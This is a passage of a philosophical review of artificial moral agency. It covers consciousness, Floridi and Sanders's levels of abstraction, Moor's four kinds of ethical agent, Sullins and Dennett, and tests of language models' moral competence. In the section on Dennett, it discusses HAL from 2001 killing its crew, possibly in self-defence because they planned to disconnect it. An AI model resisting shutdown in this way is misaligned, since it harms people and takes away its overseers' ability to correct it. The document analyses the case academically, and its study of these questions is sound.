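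The harder objection is that understanding requires some experience of pleasure or pain to build on. Semler points out that one's own experience is often a poor guide. Mel has been sad, but someone with depression might reasonably resent being told that Mel therefore understands depression. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

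But this last example also supports the other side. We presumably think an octopus's pain matters because we know what pain is like for us and suppose the octopus feels something similar. Without any such experience, the second robot might know that people avoid pain and call it bad, but still not know what is bad about it. Semler admits that her examples involve people who lack one experience, not all experience, and that her claim is somewhat speculative. She ends by placing the burden of proof on those who think consciousness is necessary, and she has shown that they need a better argument, but she hasn't shown that they are wrong.

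Suppose now that each robot had finished handing out the lunches before helping the man, then admitted that this was wrong, explained why, and offered to make it up to him. Semler discusses a zombie that does much the same after harming someone, and sees no reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. She accepts that philosophers who treat emotions as central to responsibility will disagree. If blame is partly a demand for remorse, the second robot can apologise but can't feel the remorse we are demanding.

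Semler (2025) argues in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, that current AI systems are not moral agents because they lack mental states, and with them the capacity for intentional action, and have only minimal moral competence. On her account, their lack of consciousness is not what rules them out.

### Whether anyone could tell the robots apart

Nobody watching the two robots could tell which one felt distress. Gudmunsen, in *Artificial Moral Agency*, examines an argument that turns this difficulty into a case against the consciousness requirement. He calls it the Epistemic Challenge:

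1. People do not know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they don't know this, their judgements about who is a moral agent cannot depend on who is conscious.
3. If those judgements cannot depend on consciousness, moral agency does not require it.
4. So moral agency does not require consciousness.

One reply is that we do know other people are conscious, because they have brains like ours and it would be very odd if only one of these brains produced experiences. Gudmunsen finds this convincing and narrows the argument to non-humans.

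The other reply is that a condition can be necessary even if nobody can check for it. As Himma put it in 2009, if moral agency requires consciousness and we can't tell what is conscious, then we can't tell what is a moral agent either. Gudmunsen answers with a thought experiment about a planet where half the water-like liquid is H2O and half is another substance, and nobody can ever tell the two apart. He argues that the inhabitants' word "water" must refer to both. Similarly, he thinks "moral agent" can't refer only to conscious beings if nobody can ever know which beings are conscious.

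The thought experiment works less well once Gudmunsen has narrowed the argument. On his planet, nobody can identify any H2O, but he has granted that we can identify conscious humans. We are therefore more like people who know that their own wells contain H2O but aren't sure about the wells abroad. Their word "water" could plausibly mean H2O even if they didn't know whether foreign wells contained any.

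He replies that it would be unjustifiably anthropocentric to use what we know about humans to set the conditions for moral agency in everything else. That would be a fair objection to the claim that only humans can be moral agents, but not to uncertainty about whether a particular robot is one, which does not exclude the robot.

It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that a consciousness requirement would make our judgements about machines unstable. We would have to revise them whenever a new theory of consciousness became popular, even if no machine had changed. Véliz avoids some of this instability by putting the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms are sentient. She can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it about rocks either. This rule works for a spam filter but helps less with the two robots, because neither would count as a moral agent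 by default, even though the first one feels distress.

The philosophers Peter Carruthers and David Papineau argue that there may be no fact about whether many animals are conscious. When people are conscious, they argue, their brains have both a certain functional organisation and a certain kind of tissue, and nothing in our use of the word "conscious" settles which of the two it refers to. A robot might have the organisation without the tissue. If they are right, more research would not tell us whether such a robot was conscious, and if moral agency requires consciousness, whether the robot was a moral agent would be just as unsettled. But their argument depends on a disputed theory of how our concepts of experience work, and Gudmunsen offers the argument only as additional support.

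### Agents that nobody can wrong

Another argument for a consciousness requirement is based on who can be a moral patient. In 2008, the philosopher Steve Torrance described an "organic view", which holds that only moral patients can be moral agents and only sentient beings are moral patients. On this view, machines can't be moral agents because they are not sentient. Sentience, on the same view, probably depends on being a living thing that organises and maintains itself. Torrance's *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (2014) still ties a being's status as a moral patient closely to its ability to experience satisfaction or suffering.

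The organic view's surprising premise is that moral agents must also be moral patients. It holds that moral agents need a kind of rationality that includes empathy, which only beings with feelings of their own can have. The argument therefore depends on the same claim about empathy that Semler disputes, and the premise about patients adds little to it. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, rejects that premise. He also argues that the organic view fails to show that machines cannot be patients, partly because its notion of sentience is unclear and hard to test for.

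Many philosophers have assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi and J. W. Sanders called the idea of an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such a being. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that a machine might be such an agent. A system without consciousness might be a moral agent in a limited sense, they suggest, if it could analyse complicated situations, weigh competing moral principles and reach well-grounded decisions in a wide range of new cases. A toaster with a warning light would not be one, even if its designers added the light to prevent burns, because the toaster doesn't deliberate.

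Formosa and colleagues then argue that such a system would not be a moral patient, because a patient must be able to register consciously that something has promoted or frustrated its interests. This doesn't strictly require pleasure or pain. In their example, a "Vulcan" who never feels good or bad would still be a patient, because it is consciously aware that someone has thwarted its plans.

On this view, a visitor who kicked the first robot would wrong it, but one who kicked the second would only damage the care home's property. The second robot would still have a duty to help the man on the floor, and would act wrongly if it left him there. This is odd but not contradictory. Floridi and Sanders are right that the world can affect any real machine, but that isn't enough to make a machine a moral patient.

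Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness. They do not claim to have shown that such agents are possible, and they say that anyone who thinks agency requires consciousness can reject their example. They also admit that their claim about patients needs more defence, since some people think we can wrong an ecosystem. On views that allow for patients without consciousness, the second robot might be a patient as well as an agent. The example therefore can't prove that agency is possible without consciousness, but it removes one reason for thinking that it isn't.

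Even if the second robot is a moral agent, people might not want it in every job that calls for one. Semler thinks its lack of consciousness would keep it out of some roles in the moral community, and she mentions robot judges. Someone who objects to letting such a robot pass sentence would have to explain why a judge needs to be conscious, since they couldn't argue that the robot isn't a moral agent.

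## Agency defined by observable behaviour: Floridi and Sanders

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) argue that a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they call "mind-less morality". They define agency by what an observer can record, so they would not need to know which of the two care-home robots felt distress. This definition gives Floridi the separate argument he needs against using adult humans as the standard.

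### Levels of abstraction

Floridi thinks people can't agree on what an agent is because they describe things at different levels without saying so. He illustrates this with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben says the engine isn't the original and the leather is worn. Carole says the old engine used too much fuel and spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, but Anne describes it as an owner would, Ben as a mechanic would and Carole as an insurer would.

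Each speaker uses a different level of abstraction, which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a definite range of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it stands for, such as the number of previous owners. Someone who tracked everything that Anne and Ben mention would be working at a lower, more concrete level than either of them.

Floridi denies that this makes all descriptions equally good, since we can compare levels by how well they serve a purpose. Ben's level is better than Carole's for finding out why the car won't start.

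Once we have chosen the observables, their values at a given moment make up the system's state. A transition takes the system from one state to another, and transition rules determine which states can follow a given state. A transition is external if it involves input or output and internal if it doesn't, but whether we see input or output also depends on the level of abstraction. If we record a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself.

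To keep earthquakes from counting as agents, Floridi and Sanders add three criteria, which a system has to meet at the chosen level:

- *Interactivity.* The system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy.* The system can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
- *Adaptability.* The system's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

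In thirty seconds of video, a rock meets none of the criteria, although it would count as interactive if we filmed long enough to see it erode. A pendulum meets only the autonomy criterion, while a person meets all three. This sense of autonomy is much weaker than Hakli and Mäkelä's, since a pendulum does not govern itself by its own values.

### Menace, the matchbox machine

Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. It has a box for each of the 300 or so positions it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead played from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads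 with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four. Eventually the losing moves disappear and Menace never loses.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what we observe:

1. *A single game.* We see only the board and the result. Menace is interactive, because it replies to its opponent's moves, and autonomous, because nothing we can see settles which move it will make. But one game can't show whether its way of playing changes, so it is not adaptive.
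2. *A tournament.* We see a long series of games, in which Menace loses less and less often. The rule by which it picks its moves seems to be changing, so it is now adaptive as well, and therefore an agent.
3. *The whole system.* We also see the beads and the operator's instructions. Floridi says that Menace is still interactive and autonomous, but no longer adaptive. The operator has followed the same instructions all along, and only the number of beads has changed, which is part of the machine's state.

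Oddly, the people who know most about Menace have the least reason to call it an agent. If we could observe every cell in someone's brain, their learning might also look like a change of state under fixed physical laws, and they would fail the test too. Floridi can reply that the level of individual cells is not useful for thinking about people.

There is also a tension in how he applies adaptability. He says that if a system stores its transition rules in its visible state, its adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. The beads seem to be such rules, since they fix the probability of each move, yet he says that seeing them shows that Menace is not adaptive.

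For modern software, Floridi favours a level of abstraction that hides the code, because most users can't read it. At that level, a spam filter that learns from a user's corrections is an agent. On this reasoning, the filter's maker could end its agency by publishing the code, at least for anyone who read it.

### The case of H and W

To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi adds only that the agent's actions can cause moral good or evil.

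Suppose we are watching two figures, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Each records a patient's condition, adjusts the room temperature on its own initiative, and revises its procedures when treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, but the footage doesn't show which is which. Floridi concludes that if the human is a moral agent, so is the machine.

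This inference is too quick, because a good forgery may look the same on film as a genuine banknote without being genuine. We would call the human a moral agent partly because of what we know about human beings, very little of which is on the film. The example works only if the film shows everything that matters to moral agency, which someone like Johnson would deny.

### Thresholds, with a worked example

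Floridi and Sanders also define when an artificial agent is good or evil. They use a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a value. People set a limit in advance, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if the function's value never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if some action pushes the value above it.

For an email filter, the function might be the share of messages that it handles wrongly:

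(genuine messages blocked + spam let through) ÷ all messages

In an invented example, a spam filter receives 400 genuine messages and 100 spam messages a week, and its users have set a tolerance of 4%. In the first week it blocks 6 genuine messages and lets through 9 spam, so it misclassifies 15 of 500 messages, or 3%. In the second week it blocks 14 genuine messages and lets through 8 spam, so it misclassifies 22 of 500, or 4.4%. This exceeds the tolerance, so the filter is now morally evil by Floridi and Sanders's definition.

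But blocking a letter from a hospital is worse than letting an advertisement into the inbox. If we count each blocked genuine message as five errors, the value for the first week becomes (5 × 6 + 9) ÷ 500, or 7.8%, and the filter was evil from the start. Floridi accepts that people have to use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. They also need it to choose the function, so the result depends on a prior moral judgement.

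The function can also measure things that have little to do with morality. Floridi imagines a company that sells a computer game based on Menace. In his example, the program behaves unethically if it still loses after a set number of games, because customers would find it too easy and the product might fail. He admits that this takes "a little contrivance", but a program that loses at noughts and crosses is at worst a bad product. A hospital thermostat is a better example. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, which matters morally regardless of any commercial interest. Floridi thinks such thresholds for human beings are only partly measurable and usually rest on some form of consensus.

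### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi considers several reasons to think this level leaves out something essential. One is that artificial agents have no goals. He replies that we could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the criteria, and H and W would both meet it, but he leaves it out so that the theory can also cover harm produced by groups and loose networks. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes the omission and adds a fourth condition, "normativity", because people typically design artificial systems for specific objectives.

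Another objection is that a moral agent must act intentionally. Floridi answers that nobody has reliable access to another's intentions, so we should judge agents by whether they "play the 'moral game'". Whether they intend to play it matters only later, when we ask if they are responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would count human beings as moral agents even if they were mindless zombies.

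In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) reply that a state can matter even if it is hard to observe, much as Himma argued about consciousness. We never feel other people's pain, but it is central to how we judge those who hurt them. This answers the argument from access well, but it doesn't show that intentions are necessary for agency. Floridi could agree that intentions matter a great deal but say that they matter for blame rather than for agency.

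Floridi's answer about freedom is weaker. He says that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But by his own account, whether a system looks deterministic depends on the level of abstraction, and it may seem non-deterministic only because we have left out whatever determines its behaviour. He also assumes that the machine chooses, which is what a critic disputes. Floridi is trying to avoid the debate about determinism, but he can do so only if moral agency doesn't require the kind of freedom being debated.

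### Agents that nobody can blame

The objection he takes most seriously is that artificial agents can't be responsible for what they do. He concedes it would be ridiculous to praise or blame them, and says nobody scolds an iPhone app. But he thinks finding the source of a good or evil action is a separate task from deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame.

Floridi supports this with three examples. Parents judge the behaviour of small children who are not yet responsible for it. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, and Floridi counts them as moral agents, although the search is a game to them. Oedipus killed his father despite trying hard not to. Floridi says that Oedipus was the source of the evil but not responsible for it, and that this makes the story tragic.

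The Oedipus example does little to answer the objection to artificial agents. Floridi himself distinguishes two reasons for not holding someone responsible. It may be unfair, because they lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense to hold that kind of thing responsible at all. The objection to artificial agents is of the second kind. Oedipus is excused for the first reason, and because he was a grown man who could deliberate and knew that killing one's father is wrong, the standard account also counts him as a moral agent.

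Children and dogs are closer to the examples Floridi needs. But parents who tell off a toddler are mostly teaching it to behave, and a handler who praises a dog is training it. We can do both without thinking that the toddler or the dog is a moral agent. The examples support an important part of Floridi's case by showing that people have reasons to evaluate and correct behaviour that nobody is to blame for, but they don't show that "moral agent" is the right name for whatever we correct.

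In Floridi's sense, an agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentional states. So HAL, the computer that kills in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is accountable for the deaths if it meets the three criteria, but not responsible for them. An email filter can be accountable in this sense without being able to explain what happened or put it right.

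### Modification, isolation and deletion

Floridi nevertheless proposes sanctions for artificial agents, modelled on those for people. Mild social censure would correspond to monitoring and modifying the program, isolation to moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and capital punishment to deleting it without a backup. He points out that antivirus software already does something similar with infected files. He also suggests that most of the rules in a professional code for computing could apply to artificial agents, and that it may be time to consider agencies to police them.

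But he also says that re-engineering a harmful program doesn't punish it, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison with censure and execution seem weaker. We protect ourselves from rivers without calling them moral agents, so it may be unclear what calling programs moral agents adds.

The last of the five objections Floridi considers is a version of this question, namely whether having more moral agents helps, even if he is right. He answers that it stops us from insisting on holding someone responsible in every case. Large teams write software, often with parts from other suppliers, and programs interact in ways nobody foresaw. If we accept that the source of an evil may not be a human being, we can condemn what happened and prevent it from happening again even when we can't find a guilty person.

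Those benefits are real, but we can have most of them without his definition. After a bridge collapses, engineers look for the cause and change the design, whether or not anyone was at fault. The label is more useful for a program that keeps learning, because someone has to keep monitoring it after the original fault is fixed. Floridi also thinks the creators of artificial agents have a special responsibility for what they make, so he doesn't mean to excuse them.

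### Who chooses the level

Since whether something counts as a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction, critics have asked what makes one level the right one for morality. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Johnson and Miller (2008) argue in *Un-making artificial moral agents* that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards. Moving to a level that leaves those concepts out, and then concluding that more things are moral agents, begs the question unless there is an independent reason for choosing the new level.

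Floridi argues that the level of abstraction has to include human beings, since they are the standard case, and exclude earthquakes. But many other levels do that, including one that adds the ability to understand a moral reason. He can say that his own level is better for finding and correcting sources of harm, and it may be, but someone who wants to know whom to blame needs a lower level. By Floridi's own method, then, the three criteria can be a good way to pick out some things that need watching without defining moral agency for every purpose.

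*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) goes further, arguing that there are no natural levels of abstraction and that the level defined by the three criteria is "too artificial and too simple" to characterise morality. The level is certainly simple. Whether it is artificial matters less because Floridi judges levels by their usefulness, though he sometimes appeals to "natural" levels in his examples.

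Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare the user's view of a program with its designer's. They imagine that a table controls what the program does. If the program can't modify the table, the designer can see that it differs from a human agent, however lifelike it seems to its users. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If the program can modify the whole table, and even has a kind of learning and intentionality, they think the designer still has strong moral responsibility.

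Floridi could accept much of this. A program with a fixed table fails his own test at the designer's level, much as Menace does when we can see the beads. He never claimed that calling a program accountable makes its designer less responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that designers can foresee and change things that users can't, which is a reason to give the designer's view priority when we ask who is responsible. This reason doesn't depend on whether the program is an agent. It is strongest when the designer can see what the table will do, which may not be possible if the program rewrites its own table.

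The three criteria may also be too easy to meet. *From AI to Octopi and Back* points out that an octopus's tentacles meet all three, but denies that they are agents, because we can understand what a tentacle does only by reference to the whole animal. If that is right, something similar may be true of an email filter, whose behaviour makes little sense apart from the people who want their email sorted. Floridi could call the tentacle an agent at some level of abstraction, but then being an agent would not distinguish it from much else.

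### Moral roles without moral agency

Some critics accept that machines matter morally and object mainly to the word "agent". In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and Gimpel want to reserve "moral agent" for human beings and describe the behaviour of computers in separate terms, because they think moral agency without responsibility is an empty notion. Brey objects that the tradition has always tied moral agency closely to responsibility. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can deliberate about right and wrong but can't be responsible. This category is stricter than Floridi's because it excludes machines that don't deliberate, such as spam filters.

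Like Johnson, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri defend the standard account by distinguishing action from mere behaviour, and they argue that Floridi's criteria capture only behaviour. A system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients can have serious moral consequences without any understanding of justice or harm. They therefore distinguish having a moral role from being a moral agent. An algorithm that removes racial discrimination from lending decisions has a moral role because it makes the outcome fairer, but this doesn't make it a moral agent.

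They also accuse Floridi of moving from the claim that something is an agent at some level of abstraction to the claim that it really is an agent. Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker doesn't give it a mind. Floridi would answer that he never said it did, and that nothing is an agent independently of a level of abstraction. The accusation is fairer when he calls for expanding the class of moral agents, because there he drops the qualification about levels that his theory requires.

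Much of this dispute is about which vocabulary is more misleading. Both sides can agree that a faulty spam filter caused harm, that someone should repair it, and that it would be silly to be angry with it. Floridi thinks the traditional vocabulary leads us to look for culprits who may not exist, while his critics think his vocabulary makes the filter sound too much like a person. The critics have the better case about ordinary usage, since most people who hear that a program is a moral agent will assume it can be blamed.

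### A language model that learns only within a conversation

Many chatbots run on language models whose weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during use. The models still adapt within a conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy, for example, later recipes will usually leave out nuts.

The model is clearly interactive, but its autonomy is less certain. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes plain models as passive, because they produce output only in response to specific input, and contrasts them with agents, which have some autonomy. But Menace doesn't play unless someone starts a game either, and Floridi counted it as autonomous because its moves looked non-deterministic. By the same standard, a chatbot that picks its words partly at random is autonomous. If we record each word as it appears, we also see the model change state many times after the user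 has stopped typing.

Adaptability again depends on what we observe:

1. *A single reply.* We can't see any change in how the model responds, so it is not adaptive.
2. *A whole conversation.* The same request for a biscuit recipe gets a different answer after the user has mentioned her allergy. The rule that leads from requests to answers seems to have changed, so the model is adaptive.
3. *The weights and the full text that the model receives.* The earlier messages are now part of the input to each reply, and the calculation that turns input into output is the same throughout. The model is not adaptive.

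So far the chatbot resembles Menace, but Menace looks more adaptive the longer we watch. If the chatbot has no memory between conversations, we see no learning at a fourth level, where we compare the starts of many separate conversations, so an observer who watched it for a year might see less adaptation than one who watched for ten minutes.

At the level of the conversation, the model is an agent, and since bad advice can make someone ill, it is also a moral agent. Suppose it recommends an almond cake despite the allergy. Floridi would call the model accountable and recommend modifying it. The user can modify it by correcting it, but the change lasts only until the conversation ends. A lasting repair might require engineers to retrain the weights, and his theory doesn't count the model as an agent at the level where they would be working. This is consistent, but it suggests that calling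 the model a moral agent does little to help the people who have to fix it.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi now presents AI in general as a new form of agency. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without being intelligent or understanding anything. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of a lecture by Floridi, says that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or "genuine reasoning". Floridi suggests that we ask what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether AI really thinks.

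This fits the three criteria but goes beyond the original theory. Floridi and Sanders said that their approach avoided the question of whether artificial agents have mental states, but Floridi now says that they don't. The three criteria don't cover what happens inside a system, so he needs other evidence for this claim. He also once warned against "psychological speculation" about what lies behind behaviour. That warning should apply to confident denials of understanding as well as to confident claims of it. Philosophers such as Cappelen and Dever think that what language models do is good evidence that they have beliefs and intentions.

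*Transforming Agency* (2024) objects to Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" for the opposite reason, arguing that language models are not autonomous agents at all. It also warns against dismissing the models as "stochastic parrots" that merely repeat patterns in text. Floridi's earlier theory gives him a reply to the objection that the phrase grants the models agency, but not to the objection that it denies them intelligence. He can reply that a model can be an agent at one level and not at another.

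## Degrees of moral agency in machine ethics

Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't distinguish a spam filter that causes harm from a machine that can weigh one person's needs against another's. Machine ethicists want to build the second kind, so they have more use for models in which moral agency comes in degrees or has several separate conditions.

### Moor's four kinds

James Moor, whose definition of computer ethics opened the field, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006. He restated them in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007):

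- *Ethical impact agents* do things that have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. An example is an aircraft device that warns pilots when they are near the ground.
- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
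- *Full ethical agents* can also make ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations, and they have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

A machine can be more than one kind of ethical agent, and the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. Agents can also be unethical. For example, a home computer that a virus has set up to send spam is an implicit unethical agent.

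Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) he suggested testing them by asking them to justify their decisions, because people often disagree about which decision is right. If an explicit agent malfunctioned, he would hold it causally responsible and repair it.

Moor expected some people to draw a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything else. They might argue that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, or that no machine can become one. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, defends a version of the first argument, on which the weaker kinds are not agents at all. This seems right about a watch, but it is less plausible for a machine that can resolve a conflict between two duties. The roboticist Alan Winfield accepts the scheme but warns in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that the steps are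 uneven, with a small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger one to explicit agents, and then "a huge gulf" to full agents.

### Two scales, three questions and a guilty mind

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy (what a machine can do by itself) and sensitivity to moral considerations. In Yale Scientific's examples, a hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity, while a thermostat can sense the temperature and turn on a furnace. Full moral agency lies at the top of both scales.

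Between these extremes, *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* distinguishes two stages. A machine has operational morality if its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program suitable responses. When it will face situations they cannot foresee, it needs functional morality, the capacity to assess moral challenges itself. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) match these stages to Moor's implicit and explicit agents. They recommend implicit agents wherever possible, since engineers can check an implicit agent's moral choices while building it.

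John Sullins, who used the human nurse as his standard, gives three conditions instead of a scale. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, asks:

1. Is the robot autonomous, in the sense that nobody controls it directly?
2. Can we explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it a predisposition or intention to do good or harm?
3. Can we make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent?

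For Sullins, a robot is a moral agent if the answer to all three questions is yes at a reasonable level of abstraction. Its intentions and beliefs need only be apparent, because nobody can prove that other people have real ones either. It also doesn't need a strong kind of free will. Selmer Bringsjord had argued that his robot PERI could not be a moral agent, since its program determined whether it held on to a globe or dropped it. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program people in much the same way. He would treat machines that don't meet all three conditions like guard dogs and place most of the blame on their owners and operators.

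Daniel Dennett sets a more demanding condition. He holds that moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. His essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), reprinted as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. It doesn't require remorse, so Spock from *Star Trek* could be guilty of murder. Dennett thinks the chess computer Deep Blue had simple beliefs and desires about the board. He credits Deep Blue, not its designers, with beating Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. But Deep Blue could not examine or criticise its own way of playing.

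HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to have these. It says it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission, so it has noticed one of its own thoughts and wants it gone. HAL could therefore be guilty of murder, but Dennett also considers possible defences. HAL may have suffered something like an emotional breakdown, or its training may have amounted to brainwashing. It may also have killed in self-defence, because the crew planned to disconnect it and it may not have known that this was reversible.

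### Four systems under each model

The examples in this section are a cash machine, Amazon's recruitment program, a care robot and a current AI agent. Adam Poulsen proposes the care robot in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Its basic safety is fixed, but it can adapt its care to each patient's values, for instance by recognising that a patient needs company. The AI agent is a language model that a landlord has connected to his email, his tenants' records and a plumber's booking system. When two tenants ask for repairs, it sends the plumber first to the flat that has a newborn baby and no heating, although the other tenant wrote earlier.

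| System | Moor's kinds | Autonomy and moral sensitivity | Sullins's three conditions | Beliefs about its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | Implicit | Little of either; operational morality | Fails | None |
| Recruitment program | Ethical impact, later partly implicit | Some autonomy, no moral sensitivity | Fails | None |
| Care robot | Explicit, with implicit safety limits | Limited autonomy, high sensitivity within its job; functional morality | Might pass | Not needed for the job |
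| AI agent | Explicit | High autonomy, uneven sensitivity; functional morality | Passes in some jobs | Apparent, but disputed |

Moor himself gives the cash machine as an example of an implicit agent, because it checks the customer's balance and has to pay out the right amount. The other entries apply the definitions to new cases and can be disputed.

Amazon's program fits these models badly. At first it was only an ethical impact agent. When Amazon edited it to treat words such as "women's" neutrally, it gained a built-in ethical consideration and became partly implicit. We could also call it an implicit unethical agent, like the spam-sending computer, but somebody set that computer up deliberately, whereas the program learned from old CVs to penalise such words. It had neither operational nor functional morality, since its designers didn't foresee what it would do and it couldn't assess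 whether its scores were fair. People would naturally say that it was biased against women, which sounds like Sullins's predisposition to do harm, but we don't need to describe it that way because the weights it gave to certain words explain its scores well enough.

The program also shows that the sensitivity scale is ambiguous. If sensitivity just means being able to use an input, as a thermostat uses temperature, the program was very sensitive to signs of gender. The scale makes sense only if it measures whether a machine can treat a fact as morally relevant.

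The models differ most in how they classify the landlord's agent. It weighed the baby's need for heat against the other tenant's longer wait and can explain its decision, so it qualifies as an explicit agent in at least some situations. In 2009 Moor still called such machines futuristic, and thought their lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to the project. Current language models have greatly weakened that objection.

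Under Sullins's conditions, whether the agent is a moral agent depends on its job. The landlord has put it in charge of repairs, and it is hard to explain what it did without assuming that it has a responsibility to the tenants. But if he asked the same model to tidy a spreadsheet, it would apparently stop being a moral agent. People remain moral agents outside work, even though some of their duties come with their jobs. The third condition therefore seems better suited to determining what an agent owes people than to deciding whether it is a moral agent.

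Dennett noted that Deep Blue could not discuss its own play. The landlord's agent can comment on its plan, notice that it relied on an out-of-date address, and change the plan. Dennett would ascribe beliefs to a system if doing so helped to predict its behaviour. By that test, the agent may well have beliefs about its own beliefs, provided that its comments about itself match what it then does.

The choice of model also affects how we should treat the agent. Moor says that explicit agents have no rights and that we can simply repair them. Sullins says that a robot that meets his three conditions has moral rights as well as responsibilities, even if it is not a person.

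### Whether a machine could be a different kind of moral agent

None of these models includes the human-only claim, that only human beings can be moral agents, but all of them keep the human-standard claim. Moor models his highest grade of agent on a normal adult, though the agent may have metal parts, and Sullins looks for responsibilities equivalent to those of "capable human adults". Dennett decides whether HAL had an excuse by imagining what he himself would do in HAL's place.

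Some writers hint at an alternative to human-centred accounts. Sullins accepts that a robot's moral status could one day exceed ours. Moor observes that people seem to need free will partly because they have to resist temptation, and asks why robots can't be "more like angels than us". After all, a chess program can play well without choosing its moves freely. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* suggests that the faculties a machine needs depend on its work. A financial system could calculate people's overall welfare without emotional intelligence, but a home robot would have to recognise when someone was upset.

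The rules of chess determine who has won, but no comparable rules determine whether a machine has acted well, so we have to use our own moral judgement. We can judge what a machine does by human standards without requiring it to have human capacities. Sullins praises a good guide dog for helping a blind person, although the dog doesn't reason about it as a human helper would.

On the standard account, a guide dog is not a moral agent, so a machine would need capacities that a guide dog lacks. A reasonable requirement is that it responds to moral considerations in new situations and that the reasons it gives also guide its later actions. This requirement comes from the idea of acting for moral reasons and leaves out much of adult human psychology. Some philosophers think moral agency also takes consciousness, as the case of the two care-home robots illustrated. An agent that met the requirement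 might have no temptations to resist, and it might exist in thousands of copies. Dennett points out that engineers could duplicate HAL as easily as compact discs. It would be absurd to punish a man for what his identical twin did, but if one copy of the landlord's agent treated a tenant unfairly, it would be sensible to correct every copy.

Someone who ties moral agency to responsibility can reply that a thing we merely correct is never accountable for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä would add that no set of capacities could make a robot responsible, because its history prevents it. The human standard is therefore easier to defend as an account of who can be blamed than of what can act for moral reasons. A machine of a different kind might act for moral reasons without meeting the conditions for blame.

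### Testing the moral competence of language models

Recent work on language models mostly leaves the question of moral agency open and asks how well a model handles moral problems. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and only simulate moral agency. He thinks older tests, such as demanding a full explanation of every decision, suit programs with explicit rules better than models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. He proposes ten criteria:

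- *Moral concordance:* its behaviour fits widely accepted moral principles.
- *Context sensitivity:* it adjusts to the morally relevant details of a situation.
- *Normative integrity:* it keeps to a defined set of values and resists biases in its data.
- *Metaethical awareness:* it acknowledges reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty.
- *Systemic resilience:* it keeps behaving well under attack or stress.
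- *Trustworthiness:* its performance on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- *Corrigibility:* people can reliably correct or retrain it.
- *Partial transparency:* it offers useful insight into its decisions.
- *Functional autonomy:* it can handle morally significant tasks without constant oversight.
- *Moral imagination:* it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise flawed norms.

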